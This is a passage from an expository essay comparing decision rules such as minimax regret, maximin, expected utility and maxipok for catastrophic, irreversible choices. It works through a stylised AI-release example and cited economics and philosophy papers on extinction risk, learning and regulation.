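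| All states count alike, however likely | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Splitting one state into two identical ones changes nothing | Keeps, if its probability is divided between them | Keeps | Keeps |

The last two conditions together rule out probabilities. Giving every state the same probability would treat them all alike, and in the release example it would put the chance of danger at 50 percent and lead to testing. But if "dangerous" is split into "fails suddenly" and "fails slowly", with the same utilities, equal probabilities put the chance of danger at two thirds and the decision changes to holding. Splitting a state this way does not change the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

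Puppe and Schlag show which axioms separate maximin from minimax regret. Both rules satisfy the last two conditions in the table and several others, such as preferring a policy that does strictly better in every state. Given these shared conditions and some overlap in the utilities possible in different states, maximin is the only rule that also satisfies full independence of irrelevant alternatives and a weak version of Chernoff's axiom about imposed risks. Minimax regret is the only rule that also satisfies the full version of Chernoff's axiom and a weak version of independence. Puppe and Schlag use Chernoff's axiom in place of Milnor's condition on constants, which they think has little intuitive appeal. No rule can satisfy both axioms in full along with all the shared conditions, because it would have to be both maximin and minimax regret, and these two rules disagree. Keeping both axioms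 therefore requires giving up one of the shared conditions, which expected utility does by treating some states as more likely than others.

Combining regrets in a different way would not help either. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that score each option by a continuous function of its regrets, where raising a regret never improves the score and there are at least three options. They prove that any such rule that is independent of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. In their proof, improving a third option can raise the regrets of two others by the same amount in any scenario. For this never to change how the two are ranked, the rule must depend only on the differences between their regrets, and it must add up those differences with a fixed weight for each scenario, which acts as a probability. The proof does not cover regret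 measured from the median.

Later axioms for minimax regret keep a limited form of independence. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) brings several versions of the rule into one framework. Under its axioms, a new option can change the choice only if the company chooses that option or if it does better than every existing option in some state. Hayashi's axioms for worst-case expected regret drop Milnor's requirement that all states count alike, so a person can dislike regret and still think some states more likely than others.

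Narrowing the set of priors also reduces the influence of the list. If the chance of danger is between 1 and 75 percent, the defensive programme raises the worst expected regret of testing from 50 to 87.5, but the figure for holding is higher, at 99.5, so the company still chooses to test. With a lower limit of 1 percent, the programme changes the choice only if the upper limit is above about 88 percent. With a single prior, the programme could never change the choice. Stoye uses this connection in reverse, to infer that people regard the probabilities as uncertain when their choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

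### Is dependence on the list a fault?

Chernoff, who raised the objection in 1954, called it "very serious". He felt that an undesirable option should have no influence on the choice among the rest. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making*, he gave no further argument. The economist Amartya Sen replied in 1993 that satisfying an axiom of this kind is not in itself a sound test of a decision rule, because the context of the decision matters. For example, if experts propose a defensive programme, they may think the system is dangerous, and the company could reasonably become more cautious. But that would be a reason to revise the probabilities, whereas the regret calculation switches to holding even if the company learns nothing new from the proposal.

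Manski defends regret as a measure of how much a decision suffers from ignorance of the true state, compared with the best that was achievable. On this view, regret should depend on the list of options. A company that held back a dangerous system had done as well as it could before anyone thought of the defensive programme, but once the programme exists, the same company has missed a chance to gain 50. This explains why the regrets go up, but it is a less convincing reason for the ranking to change, because testing and holding miss the same chance in the same state. The ranking changes only because only each policy's largest regret counts.

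Manski also argued in 2011 that violating the axiom matters only if it harms the decision maker, and that it never forces anyone to choose a dominated option. In the example, holding is not dominated, because neither testing nor the programme is better than it in both states. Critics can point to the lottery that averages 13 in each state, but that objection does not apply to a company that would never decide a release by lottery.

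Some evidence suggests that the harm is small on average. Anderson and Zachary imagine a planner with three options and two equally likely scenarios, and draw all six costs at random between 0 and 1. Minimizing the maximum cost leads to an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret to 0.329. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimized expected cost would average 0.325, the best possible result. Minimax regret therefore closes about four fifths of the gap between minimizing the maximum cost and minimizing expected cost in this setting. But a simulation with random costs is weak evidence about decisions in which one entry is a catastrophe, and nobody in this one was trying to manipulate the list.

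A more practical reply is to set rules for the list of options. A regulator could close the list before anyone calculates regrets, admit only options that somebody has the money and authority to carry out, and have someone other than the sponsor estimate the benefits. It could also repeat the calculation leaving out each losing option in turn, and publish any change in the result. These rules would exclude the extravagant release scheme and make it harder to inflate the value of a defensive programme. They would not exclude a defensive programme that really was worth 50, and adding one would still move the choice from testing to holding.

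Such rules also assume that people can agree on which options are feasible. Manski's framework takes the set of options as given, but in AI policy people often dispute it. Some think an international pause is realistic and others think it is a fantasy, so a regulator that uses minimax regret has to decide whether to include it before calculating regret. Options can also drop off the list as time passes, and Hayashi examines how far a person whose choices depend on the list can remain consistent when that happens.

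## How large the irreversible loss is, and on which side it falls

So far, the release example has set the loss from a disaster at 1,000, ten times the gain from an immediate safe release. Nobody knows the right figure for the end of civilization, and changing it affects the two rules very differently. If the loss is L, releasing a dangerous system has a utility of −L, and testing one has a utility of −0.06L, because the test misses 6 percent of dangerous systems. The other entries stay the same.

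The largest regret is L for releasing now, 100 for holding, and the greater of 20 and 0.06L for testing. The minimax regret choice therefore switches from testing to holding once 0.06L exceeds 100, at an L of about 1,667. Under expected utility, the switch also depends on p, the probability that the system is dangerous. Testing has an expected utility of 80(1 − p) − 0.06pL, and holding has an expected utility of 0. Holding therefore becomes better than testing once L exceeds about 25,300 if p is 5 percent, or 132,000 if p is 1 percent.

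| Loss L | Minimax regret | Expected utility, p = 5% | Expected utility, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Test first | Release now | Release now |
| 1,000 | Test first | Test first | Release now |
| 2,000 | Hold | Test first | Release now |
| 10,000 | Hold | Test first | Test first |
| 50,000 | Hold | Hold | Test first |
| 200,000 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

At a loss of 2,000, a company that maximizes expected utility and puts the probability of catastrophe, p, at 1 percent releases at once, while a company using minimax regret holds. Minimax regret switches to holding at the same loss as an expected-utility maximizer who puts p at 4/9, or about 44 percent. A maximizer with a lower estimate switches only at a larger loss.

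A more accurate test raises the value of L at which the company switches away from testing. Under minimax regret, that threshold is 100 divided by the miss rate, so halving the miss rate to 3 percent doubles the threshold to about 3,333. If L were a million, the company would test only if the test missed fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous systems.

### Why the rules converge when holding is safe

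Holding has a utility of 0 and a largest regret of 100, whatever the size of L. The other two policies both carry some chance of disaster, so as L grows, their expected utilities fall, and their largest regrets rise, without limit. For any p above zero, expected utility and minimax regret therefore both recommend holding once L is large enough, while maximin recommends it at every L. If the company's priors run from 1 to 75 percent, holding has the highest expected utility under all of them once L passes 132,000, so the executives no longer need to settle their disagreement.

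The convergence can be slow. At a loss of one million, testing still has the higher expected utility if p is below about 0.13 percent. If the company cannot rule out a p of zero, no loss is large enough to make the same choice best under every prior.

If holding is also risky, the two rules may disagree however large L becomes. Suppose that without a safe AI system there is a 2 percent chance of an equally bad disaster from another source, such as an engineered pandemic, and that a safe system would prevent it. Holding then carries a 2 percent chance of disaster whether the system is safe or dangerous. Testing carries none if the system is safe and 7.9 percent if it is dangerous (the 6 percent that the test misses, plus 2 percent of the other 94). Once L is above about 2,600, minimax regret recommends holding, because testing can be riskier than holding by 5.9 percentage points, while holding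 can be riskier than testing by only 2. But if p is 5 percent, the overall chance of disaster is only 0.4 percent with testing, against 2 percent with holding, so expected utility recommends testing. Raising L further increases the margin behind each recommendation.

### Infinite losses

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, neither expected utility nor minimax regret can rank testing a system first above releasing it now, even if the test catches 94 percent of dangerous systems. Withholding the system is still the best choice under both rules, as long as doing so carries no risk of extinction.

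With the pandemic risk added, all three policies have a utility of minus infinity if the system is dangerous. Their regrets in that state would be minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined. Expected utility is minus infinity for every policy, so neither rule can rank them. An infinite loss therefore leads to a recommendation only when some option carries no risk of catastrophe, and few real options are free of that risk.

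Infinities can also arise when no single outcome is infinitely bad. The economist Martin Weitzman found a case in the economics of climate change, which he called the *dismal theorem*. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. The answer is

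price = β × the average of C^(−η),

where C is future consumption as a share of today's, η measures aversion to risk, and β is a discount for time. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. If η is 2, it is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.

If the logarithm of C followed a bell curve with a known spread, the average would be finite. But the spread has to be estimated from a limited number of observations, and allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. Its tails are fatter: the probability of an extreme fall declines only as a power of the fall in log C. Suppose the power is 10. Going from a hundredth of today's consumption to a ten-thousandth doubles the fall in log C, which makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely but an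 extra unit of consumption 10,000 times more valuable. The next doubling makes the outcome another 1,000 times less likely and the extra unit another 100 million times more valuable. The average is therefore infinite. More observations raise the power, but the average remains infinite because, for large enough falls, the value still grows faster than the probability declines.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a floor under consumption, based on the value society places on its own survival. If that value per person is about 100 times current consumption, roughly what economists use for an individual life, the floor is 1 percent of current consumption; if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent. Under the theorem, the price grows without limit as the value of survival does. That value corresponds to L in the release example, and nobody can measure it with any confidence.

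### Objections to the dismal theorem

The first unit of wealth set aside for the worst futures has infinite value, but the next has only finite value, so the best sacrifice lies somewhere between nothing and everything. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews several versions of this objection and finds that they assume people can transfer wealth to the future with certainty. But cutting emissions only makes a disaster less likely, much as testing does for the company. If damage grows with the square of warming, and the probability of extreme warming falls with its square, expected welfare can be minus infinity under every emissions policy when η is above 1.5.

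Other critics reject the fat tails. One common way of representing ignorance leads to thin tails instead, and physical limits on how fast the planet can heat up may cap warming by any given date. Millner accepts that the theorem, as Weitzman states it, can fail under these assumptions. But he notes that when η is 1 or more, any chance of consumption falling to zero has the same effect as a fat tail. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman (2011) replies to critics that he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form.

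Whether the infinities arise in practice is partly an empirical question. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each to estimate the harm from one more tonne of carbon, then examined the largest results to see whether an average could exist. The tails were thin in two models, DICE and PAGE, but in the third, FUND, they were fat enough to support the theorem only at low discount rates. They also tested the theorem on 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers and did not reject it.

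Fat tails can also be a problem for minimax regret, because the largest regret may not exist. When Anthoff and Tol applied minimax regret to the FUND model in *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, they had to replace the maximum with a high percentile. This led to a tax of $100 to $170 per tonne of carbon, depending on the percentile. Using a percentile requires probabilities, which minimax regret is meant to do without. According to Tol (2015), the exercise did not support unlimited taxes, because modest taxes improved the results quickly and very high ones gradually made them worse.

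The objection Millner finds most persuasive is that the utility function is wrong. If utility has a floor, however low, the infinities disappear, and a sufficiently improbable event cannot change which of two policies is better. But a floor alone does not determine what the company should do, because the company still has to choose a value for L. Millner also shows that if a few people are extremely averse to risk, society's total loss can be infinite even when each person's loss is finite.

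Some economists think it is a mistake to ignore improbable events. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) point out that maximizing expected value can mean doing nothing about an asteroid that could wipe out humanity. They propose maximizing expected utility subject to a limit on the worst outcome. In the release example, any limit stricter than −0.06L would rule out testing, however unlikely the danger, so their proposal can be as strict as maximin.

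### Minimizing the probability of catastrophe

Another way to deal with an enormous loss is to rank policies only by how likely they are to end in catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *maxipok*. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes it as the principle that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

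A policy's expected utility is its ordinary expected benefits minus L times its probability of catastrophe. When L is large enough, the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe has the highest expected utility, which is the policy maxipok recommends. Ordinary benefits then matter only between policies with equal probabilities. Maxipok ranks testing first above releasing now because testing lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to 0.06p, whereas an infinite loss would give both policies an expected utility of negative infinity.

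If holding is perfectly safe, the company can follow maxipok without knowing p. Once the 2 percent pandemic risk is included, it needs an estimate of p. Testing is the safer policy if p is below about 25 percent, and holding is safer above that. The executive who says 1 percent would test and the one who says 75 percent would hold, so the company can't follow maxipok without settling their disagreement over p. Applying regret to the probabilities of catastrophe would avoid the need for a single p, but the company would still need estimates of the risk in each state.

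Maxipok also gives no weight to differences between futures that all count as "OK". *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1 percent to zero but make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, forming the government is worth 95 and doing without it is worth an expected 99. Maxipok still recommends forming it. The rule works well only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless, with little difference in value within each group. The paper rejects this assumption because, for instance, a permanent dictator could choose a future of almost any quality.

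### When minimax regret favours the gamble

In the release example, a larger L makes minimax regret more cautious because acting risks the large loss. But inaction can also cause irreversible losses, and if those are larger, the same rule favours the risky action.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, the only choice is to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them an average of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

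| Remaining life-years per person | Launch would succeed | Launch would fail | Lowest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

If the probability of failure is x, launching gives an expected 1,400(1 − x) years, which is more than the 40 years from never launching as long as x is below about 97 percent. Minimax regret favours launching without any estimate of x, because each person loses 40 years if the launch fails but could miss out on 1,360 if it never happens. Maximin rejects the launch, however many years success would bring.

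Regret depends on how much people could gain as well as on how much they could lose. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years of life, for a total of 60. With no change in the quality of life, launching gives more expected life-years than holding if the risk of catastrophe is below 33 percent. But the largest regret is 40 life-years for launching and 20 for holding, so minimax regret favours holding.

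People may also value additional years less as they accumulate. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. His main adjustment, taken from health economics, makes utility rise with roughly the 0.74 power of life-years. In the simple model, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 percent and leaves the minimax-regret choice unchanged. The gain would shrink much more under what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about seventy adds little. He rejects this view partly because people's reluctance to live much longer may reflect the frailty and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove.

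### Who counts in the calculation

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. Suppose humanity's future after them is worth V further life-years per living person, and only a failed launch would destroy it. The regret of a failed launch rises to 40 + V, while the regret of never launching remains 1,360 because the future survives either way. Minimax regret therefore switches to never launching when V exceeds 1,320. That threshold is equivalent to humanity continuing at its present size for another 1,320 years, with each year of life counting fully.

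The expected-utility threshold also falls, to a risk of 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + V). That threshold is 50 percent when V is 1,320, 10 percent when V is 12,200 and about 1 percent when V is 134,600. If holding also put humanity's future at risk, part of V would count in favour of launching.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving V out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's explicit restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of one perspective. He adds that many people alive today, including himself, care about future generations, so even a calculation for existing people should not ignore those who come later. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but argues that love for children, which favours delay, and love for ageing parents, which favours speed, may roughly cancel out.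 Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people who are already alive.

Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may form part of a more complex view and is worth studying separately. He also thinks that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The regret calculation partly supports them, because even a small weight can be enough. If each future life-year counts for only 1 percent of a present one, V still passes 1,320 provided humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for 132,000 years.

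Haggstrom's other main objection concerns consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Neither expected life-years nor regret depends on whether people agreed to the gamble. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent. Most of his paper concerns how long to delay a launch, a question that does not arise if the only options are launching now and never launching.

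A failed launch might also leave people in permanent servitude instead of killing them. If servitude were as bad as losing 1,320 good years on top of the original 40, it would reverse the minimax-regret choice even for someone who gave future generations no weight.

### Whether extinction is the worst outcome

Adding a large V makes holding more attractive only if humanity's future is likely to be good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers what follows if it might be very bad. He imagines four futures and measures their utility in years of extremely happy human life, counting suffering as negative. In the worst, most people live in constant pain for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy.

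Pettigrew then applies *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives more weight to an option's worse outcomes. It replaces the probability x of getting at least a given utility with a function of x, such as x^1.5. A person with that function would value an even chance of 100 units of utility or nothing about as much as a guaranteed 35, which is fairly moderate risk aversion.

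| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight under x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, but it receives only about a fifth of the weight. Suppose a donation could reduce the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and make the other three futures more likely in proportion. It would raise expected utility by about a billion happy life-years but lower risk-weighted expected utility, because the added chance of misery would outweigh the added chance of happiness. A donation that made a painless extinction more likely would rank above both this one and doing nothing.

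Pettigrew does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the underlying ethics, and he remains undecided. His result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it depends more on other assumptions. At this level of risk aversion, it reverses if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. It also reverses fairly quickly if the charities spend some of the money on making good futures more likely than bad ones. Someone worried about the long miserable future may therefore do better to work on improving the future than to hasten extinction.

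The rules that don't use probabilities do no better here. Suppose the choice is between ending humanity painlessly and letting it continue, with either the long happy future or the long miserable one to follow. Maximin recommends extinction, since 10⁴ is better than −10¹⁹. The largest regret is 10¹⁹ − 10⁴ for ending humanity and 10¹⁹ + 10⁴ for letting it continue, so minimax regret also recommends extinction, by 20,000 life-years. Learning that the happy future is 100 times as likely would not change this result, although adding slightly more than 20,000 life-years to that future would reverse it.

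## Waiting to learn when a release cannot be taken back

Nobody can undo an extinction, but a company that holds a system back this year can still release it next year. Waiting therefore has value, because the company may learn something in the meantime and choose better. A choice between only "now" and "never" leaves this value out. With a single prior, the company can calculate how much waiting is worth. But with a range of priors, a company that minimizes worst-case expected regret may plan to release if a test result is favorable, then refuse to release after getting that result.

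### What an irreversible step gives up

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that planners who ignore what they might learn later take irreversible steps too readily. Such a step has to be worth more than everything it closes off, including the chance to act on later information.

At a 5 percent chance of danger, releasing now is worth 45 and testing first is worth 73. Waiting a year, learning nothing and then releasing would be worth only 26, so delay alone would be a mistake. The test adds 47, which is the *option value* of waiting and comes entirely from the dangerous systems that the test lets the company hold back (0.05 × 0.94 × 1000).

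Option value does not always justify waiting. At a 1 percent chance of danger, the option value is only 9.4, while delay forfeits 19.8 in benefits, so the company should release now. Waiting also does not always keep options open, since a rival may act first. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the standard theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Tan explains this by treating the race as a game in which each side tries to move before the other.

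### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether the prospect of learning favours slow or fast adoption depends on where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume it comes with time. In their model, every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology proves harmful, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. For example, if a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year, ten years without one lower the probability that the technology is harmful from 50 to 27 percent.

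A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck:

gain in output now > chance of harm × rate at which disaster arrives × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

Sectors with little potential for damage switch first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster will come.

It may be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. Suppose that a new technology is now twice as productive as the old one, which does not improve, and that in a disaster it does damage worth twice its output. The discount rate is 5 percent a year, the disaster rate is 10 percent, and the chance of getting stuck is one half. If the new technology improves by 2 percent a year, a sector should adopt it once the chance of harm falls below 23 percent. If it improves by 4 percent a year, the sector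 should wait until the chance is below 9 percent. The threshold is lower because damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because when growth almost offsets discounting, most of the benefits lie far in the future and a short delay loses little of them. In the first years, faster growth can instead favor earlier adoption, because it also widens the new technology's lead sooner.

In this model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct that. A regulator who cannot tailor taxes can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

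*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) reaches a different answer by changing one assumption. In its model, people discover harms only by using AI, not by waiting. The model has two periods, and the more widely society uses a harmful AI in the first, the more likely it is to notice the harm before the second. Suppose a period of full use brings 100 if AI is harmless and −1000 if it is harmful, and the second period counts for nine tenths as much as the first. Without learning, society should use AI if the chance of harm is below 9.1 percent. With learning, the answer depends on whether society can stop using AI after it has started.

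| Chance that AI is harmful | Use in the first period, if society can stop later | Use in the first period, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Full | Full |
| 5% to 10.7% | Full | Partial |
| 10.7% to 16% | Full | None |
| Above 16% | None | None |

(These thresholds follow from the payoffs in the 2024 draft. Slips in its algebra put the last two somewhat higher, at 12.8 and 18.8 percent.)

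If society can stop using AI later, it should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to learn, even when the odds look moderately bad. If it can't stop, the desire to learn from using AI conflicts with the need for caution. When the probability of catastrophe is between 5 and 9.1 percent, society should use less AI than it would without learning, in the hope of good news before it commits fully. Between 9.1 and 10.7 percent, it should use some AI, although without learning it would use none.

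The two models fit different harms. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, where limited use does limited damage and gives warning of worse harm. His case for early use fails if the first sign of harm is the disaster itself. Acemoglu and Lensman avoid that problem by assuming that evidence accumulates whether or not anybody adopts the technology. But waiting teaches us little about much stronger AI systems unless somebody uses the time for research.

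### How long to wait

If the only aim is to give humanity the best chance of a good future, it is better to delay launching superintelligence as long as the annual percentage increase in the probability of a successful launch exceeds humanity's annual risk of extinction from other causes. The chance of a good future is the probability that humanity survives until the launch, multiplied by the probability that the launch succeeds. Another year of waiting lowers the first probability and, if safety research is making progress, raises the second.

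Suppose research removes the remaining risk of a failed launch at a rate of 20 percent a year, and other dangers carry a 0.5 percent annual risk of extinction. It is then best to launch when the chance of failure divided by the chance of success has fallen to 0.5/20, a 2.4 percent risk of failure. A government that faces a 2 percent annual risk to its own survival, and cares about little else, would launch at 9.1 percent. Progress in safety can therefore backfire. If a new technique cuts the risk from 12 to 8 percent, this government might launch when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

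The answer depends heavily on the 20 percent annual rate, which nobody has measured. At 5 percent a year the acceptable risk is 9.1 percent, and at 50 percent a year it is 1 percent. Slower progress is a reason to launch at a higher risk, because waiting achieves less.

### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

In practice, the decision belongs to a firm that has different interests from society and knows things its regulator does not. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can never scale it back. The model allows learning from both the passage of time and use of the technology. The firm bears less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains. The regulator sees some of the evidence but does not know what else the firm will learn or exactly what it wants.

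Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It caps the firm at that level, charges nothing below the cap, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that no other rule guarantees society a higher expected payoff across everything the firm might learn and all the preferences their model allows it to have.

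Their argument has two steps. First, no rule can guarantee a better outcome than direct control by the regulator, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can beat direct control. Second, the speed limit guarantees an outcome at least as good as direct control. The firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, and a firm that is keener than society to scale will slow down only for news that would make society want to slow down too.

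In the release example, a regulator with a prior of 5 percent would forbid release until the system had passed the test, then lift the ban. This policy guarantees society at least 73. If the system passes but the firm privately discovers that it is dangerous, the firm withholds it because a disaster would hurt the firm too, and society does better than 73.

The speed limit is also *time-consistent*, meaning that whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot replace the rest of the rule with one that does at least as well in every case and better in some. Some other rules give society the same guarantee, such as one that rewards the firm for scaling right up to the cap. But the regulator would later gain by cancelling that reward, because the firm would then stop sooner after bad news. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent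 rule that gives the best guarantee over both learning and preferences.

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows that a steady tax on development without a cap can lead to arbitrarily bad results for society. The firm may become a little more optimistic after each stage that passes without a disaster, always just enough to continue, even when a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. A hard cap prevents this because it stops the firm however optimistic it has become.

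These guarantees set a minimum for society's expected payoff, not a limit on regret. The minimum holds whatever the firm might learn or want, but the regulator still needs a prior probability that the technology is dangerous. In the example, a regulator with a prior of 1 percent would allow an immediate release, and one with a prior of 75 percent would never lift the ban. A regulator who can't rule out either figure does not know where to set the cap.

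### A plan that the company later refuses to carry out

Suppose the company itself thinks the chance of danger could be anywhere from 1 to 75 percent. To minimize its worst-case expected regret, the company should test the system and release it if it passes. The company runs the test, and the system passes.

The company now updates every prior in its range. A dangerous system passes 6 percent of the time and a safe one always does, so after a pass, a prior probability of danger p becomes 0.06p ÷ (0.06p + 1 − p). The range shrinks to between about 0.06 and 15.3 percent. After a year's wait, releasing a safe system is worth 80 and releasing a dangerous one is worth −1000. The worst expected regret is about 0.1525 × 1000, or 152.5, for releasing and about 80 for holding. The company therefore holds the system, even though it had planned to release it after a pass.

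The chance of a pass explains the change. The company bears the loss from the delay either way, so we can set that loss aside and compare the two possible responses to a pass from the company's position before the test.

| Response to a pass | Worst prior | Expected regret before the test | Chance of a pass under that prior | Expected regret after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 75% | 45 | 29.5% | 152.5 |
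| Hold | 1% | 79.2 | 99.1% | 80 |

Before the test, the harm from releasing a dangerous system that passes gets little weight, because under the 75 percent prior the system will probably fail and never be released. Once it has passed, failure is ruled out, so that harm gets more weight. Each expected regret after a pass equals the expected regret before the test divided by the probability of passing, which differs between the two rows because their priors differ.

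With a single prior, both rows would be divided by the same number, so their order could not change. A company that used the average of its range, 38 percent, would test the system, lower its estimate to 3.5 percent after a pass, and release as planned. When the lower end of the range is 1 percent, the reversal happens whenever the upper end is above about 59 percent. Worst-case expected utility does not reverse in this example, because the highest prior is the worst one for releasing both before and after the test, but it can reverse in other problems.

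### Options that are gone and evidence that should count

Regret can produce reversals even when nobody learns anything. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a student who has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be hard. The following numbers satisfy the paper's conditions.

| Utility | Exam is hard | Exam is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 25 | 0 |
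| Play, then study | 10 | 10 |
| Play both days | 5 | 20 |

On the first day, playing and then studying has the smallest maximum regret, 15, compared with 20 for each of the other plans, so the student plays. By the second day it is too late to study on both days, and the best result still possible if the exam is hard has fallen from 25 to 10. Studying now has a maximum regret of 10 and playing has one of 5, so the student plays again. A developer could put off safety work in the same way, each time intending to start after the next release.

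The student would keep to the plan if the missed chance to study on both days still counted in the regrets. Halpern and Leung prove that, for worst-case expected regret, keeping forgone options in the comparison always prevents reversals as long as nobody learns anything new. Some philosophers and economists reply that options no longer available should not affect a choice among those that are. But someone who considers only the remaining options cannot always be consistent, because two problems can have different best plans at the start and still leave the same choices after the first step. That person must choose the same way in both problems, and so abandons one of the plans.

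The company still refuses to release after a pass, despite what it has learned, even if it keeps forgone options in the comparison. When it counts the immediate release it gave up, worth 100 for a safe system, its worst expected regret is about 169 for releasing and 100 for holding.

*Likelihood updating* does help here, because it reduces the weight of priors under which the evidence was unlikely. The company had taken the 75 percent prior as seriously after the pass as before, although a failure was much more likely than a pass under that prior. Halpern and Leung give a starker example, a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 25 and 75 percent. Someone who updates each possibility separately can watch a hundred tosses without narrowing that range at all. With likelihood updating, the 75 percent prior keeps only about 30 percent of the weight of the 1 percent prior after a pass.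 The weighted regret of releasing is then 45, against 80 for holding, so the company releases as planned.

This works because the company has nothing to regret after a failed test. Only dangerous systems fail, so it is right to hold the system back. When each possible result leaves a real risk of error, the priors that give the most regret can differ from one result to another, and the company may still want to abandon its original plan once it sees the result. Halpern and Leung show that ruling this out requires a further condition on the whole set of priors, which is often hard to meet. They also report a 1993 theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that derives a single prior from consistency over time and a few other axioms. Regret rules fall outside the theorem only because they violate one of those axioms.

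### Beliefs that would support the original plan

Lim and Park give a general account of what the company would have to believe after the pass for its original plan to make sense. If maximin or minimax regret has a least favourable prior, anyone who starts from that prior and updates it by the ordinary rules of probability will still approve of the rule's plan after seeing the evidence.

In the release example that prior is 4/7, or about 57 percent. After a pass it falls to 7.4 percent, where releasing and holding are equally good, so someone with this belief has no reason to abandon the plan. Any lower chance of danger favours release, so other beliefs would support the plan too. But the 57 percent is not an estimate of the danger, so the company has no particular reason to start from it.

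Sometimes the evidence contradicts the belief that a plan requires. Lim and Park discuss a medical example from Joerg Stoye in which a fair coin toss assigns each of 1,100 patients to an old or a new treatment. Suppose 1,000 get the old treatment and 550 of them recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. The minimax-regret rule for this kind of trial compares how far the number of recoveries in each group exceeds half the group. The excess is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new, so the rule picks the old one. Every least favourable prior puts the true difference between the recovery rates at about 2.3 percentage points, one way or the other, but the data show a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2.

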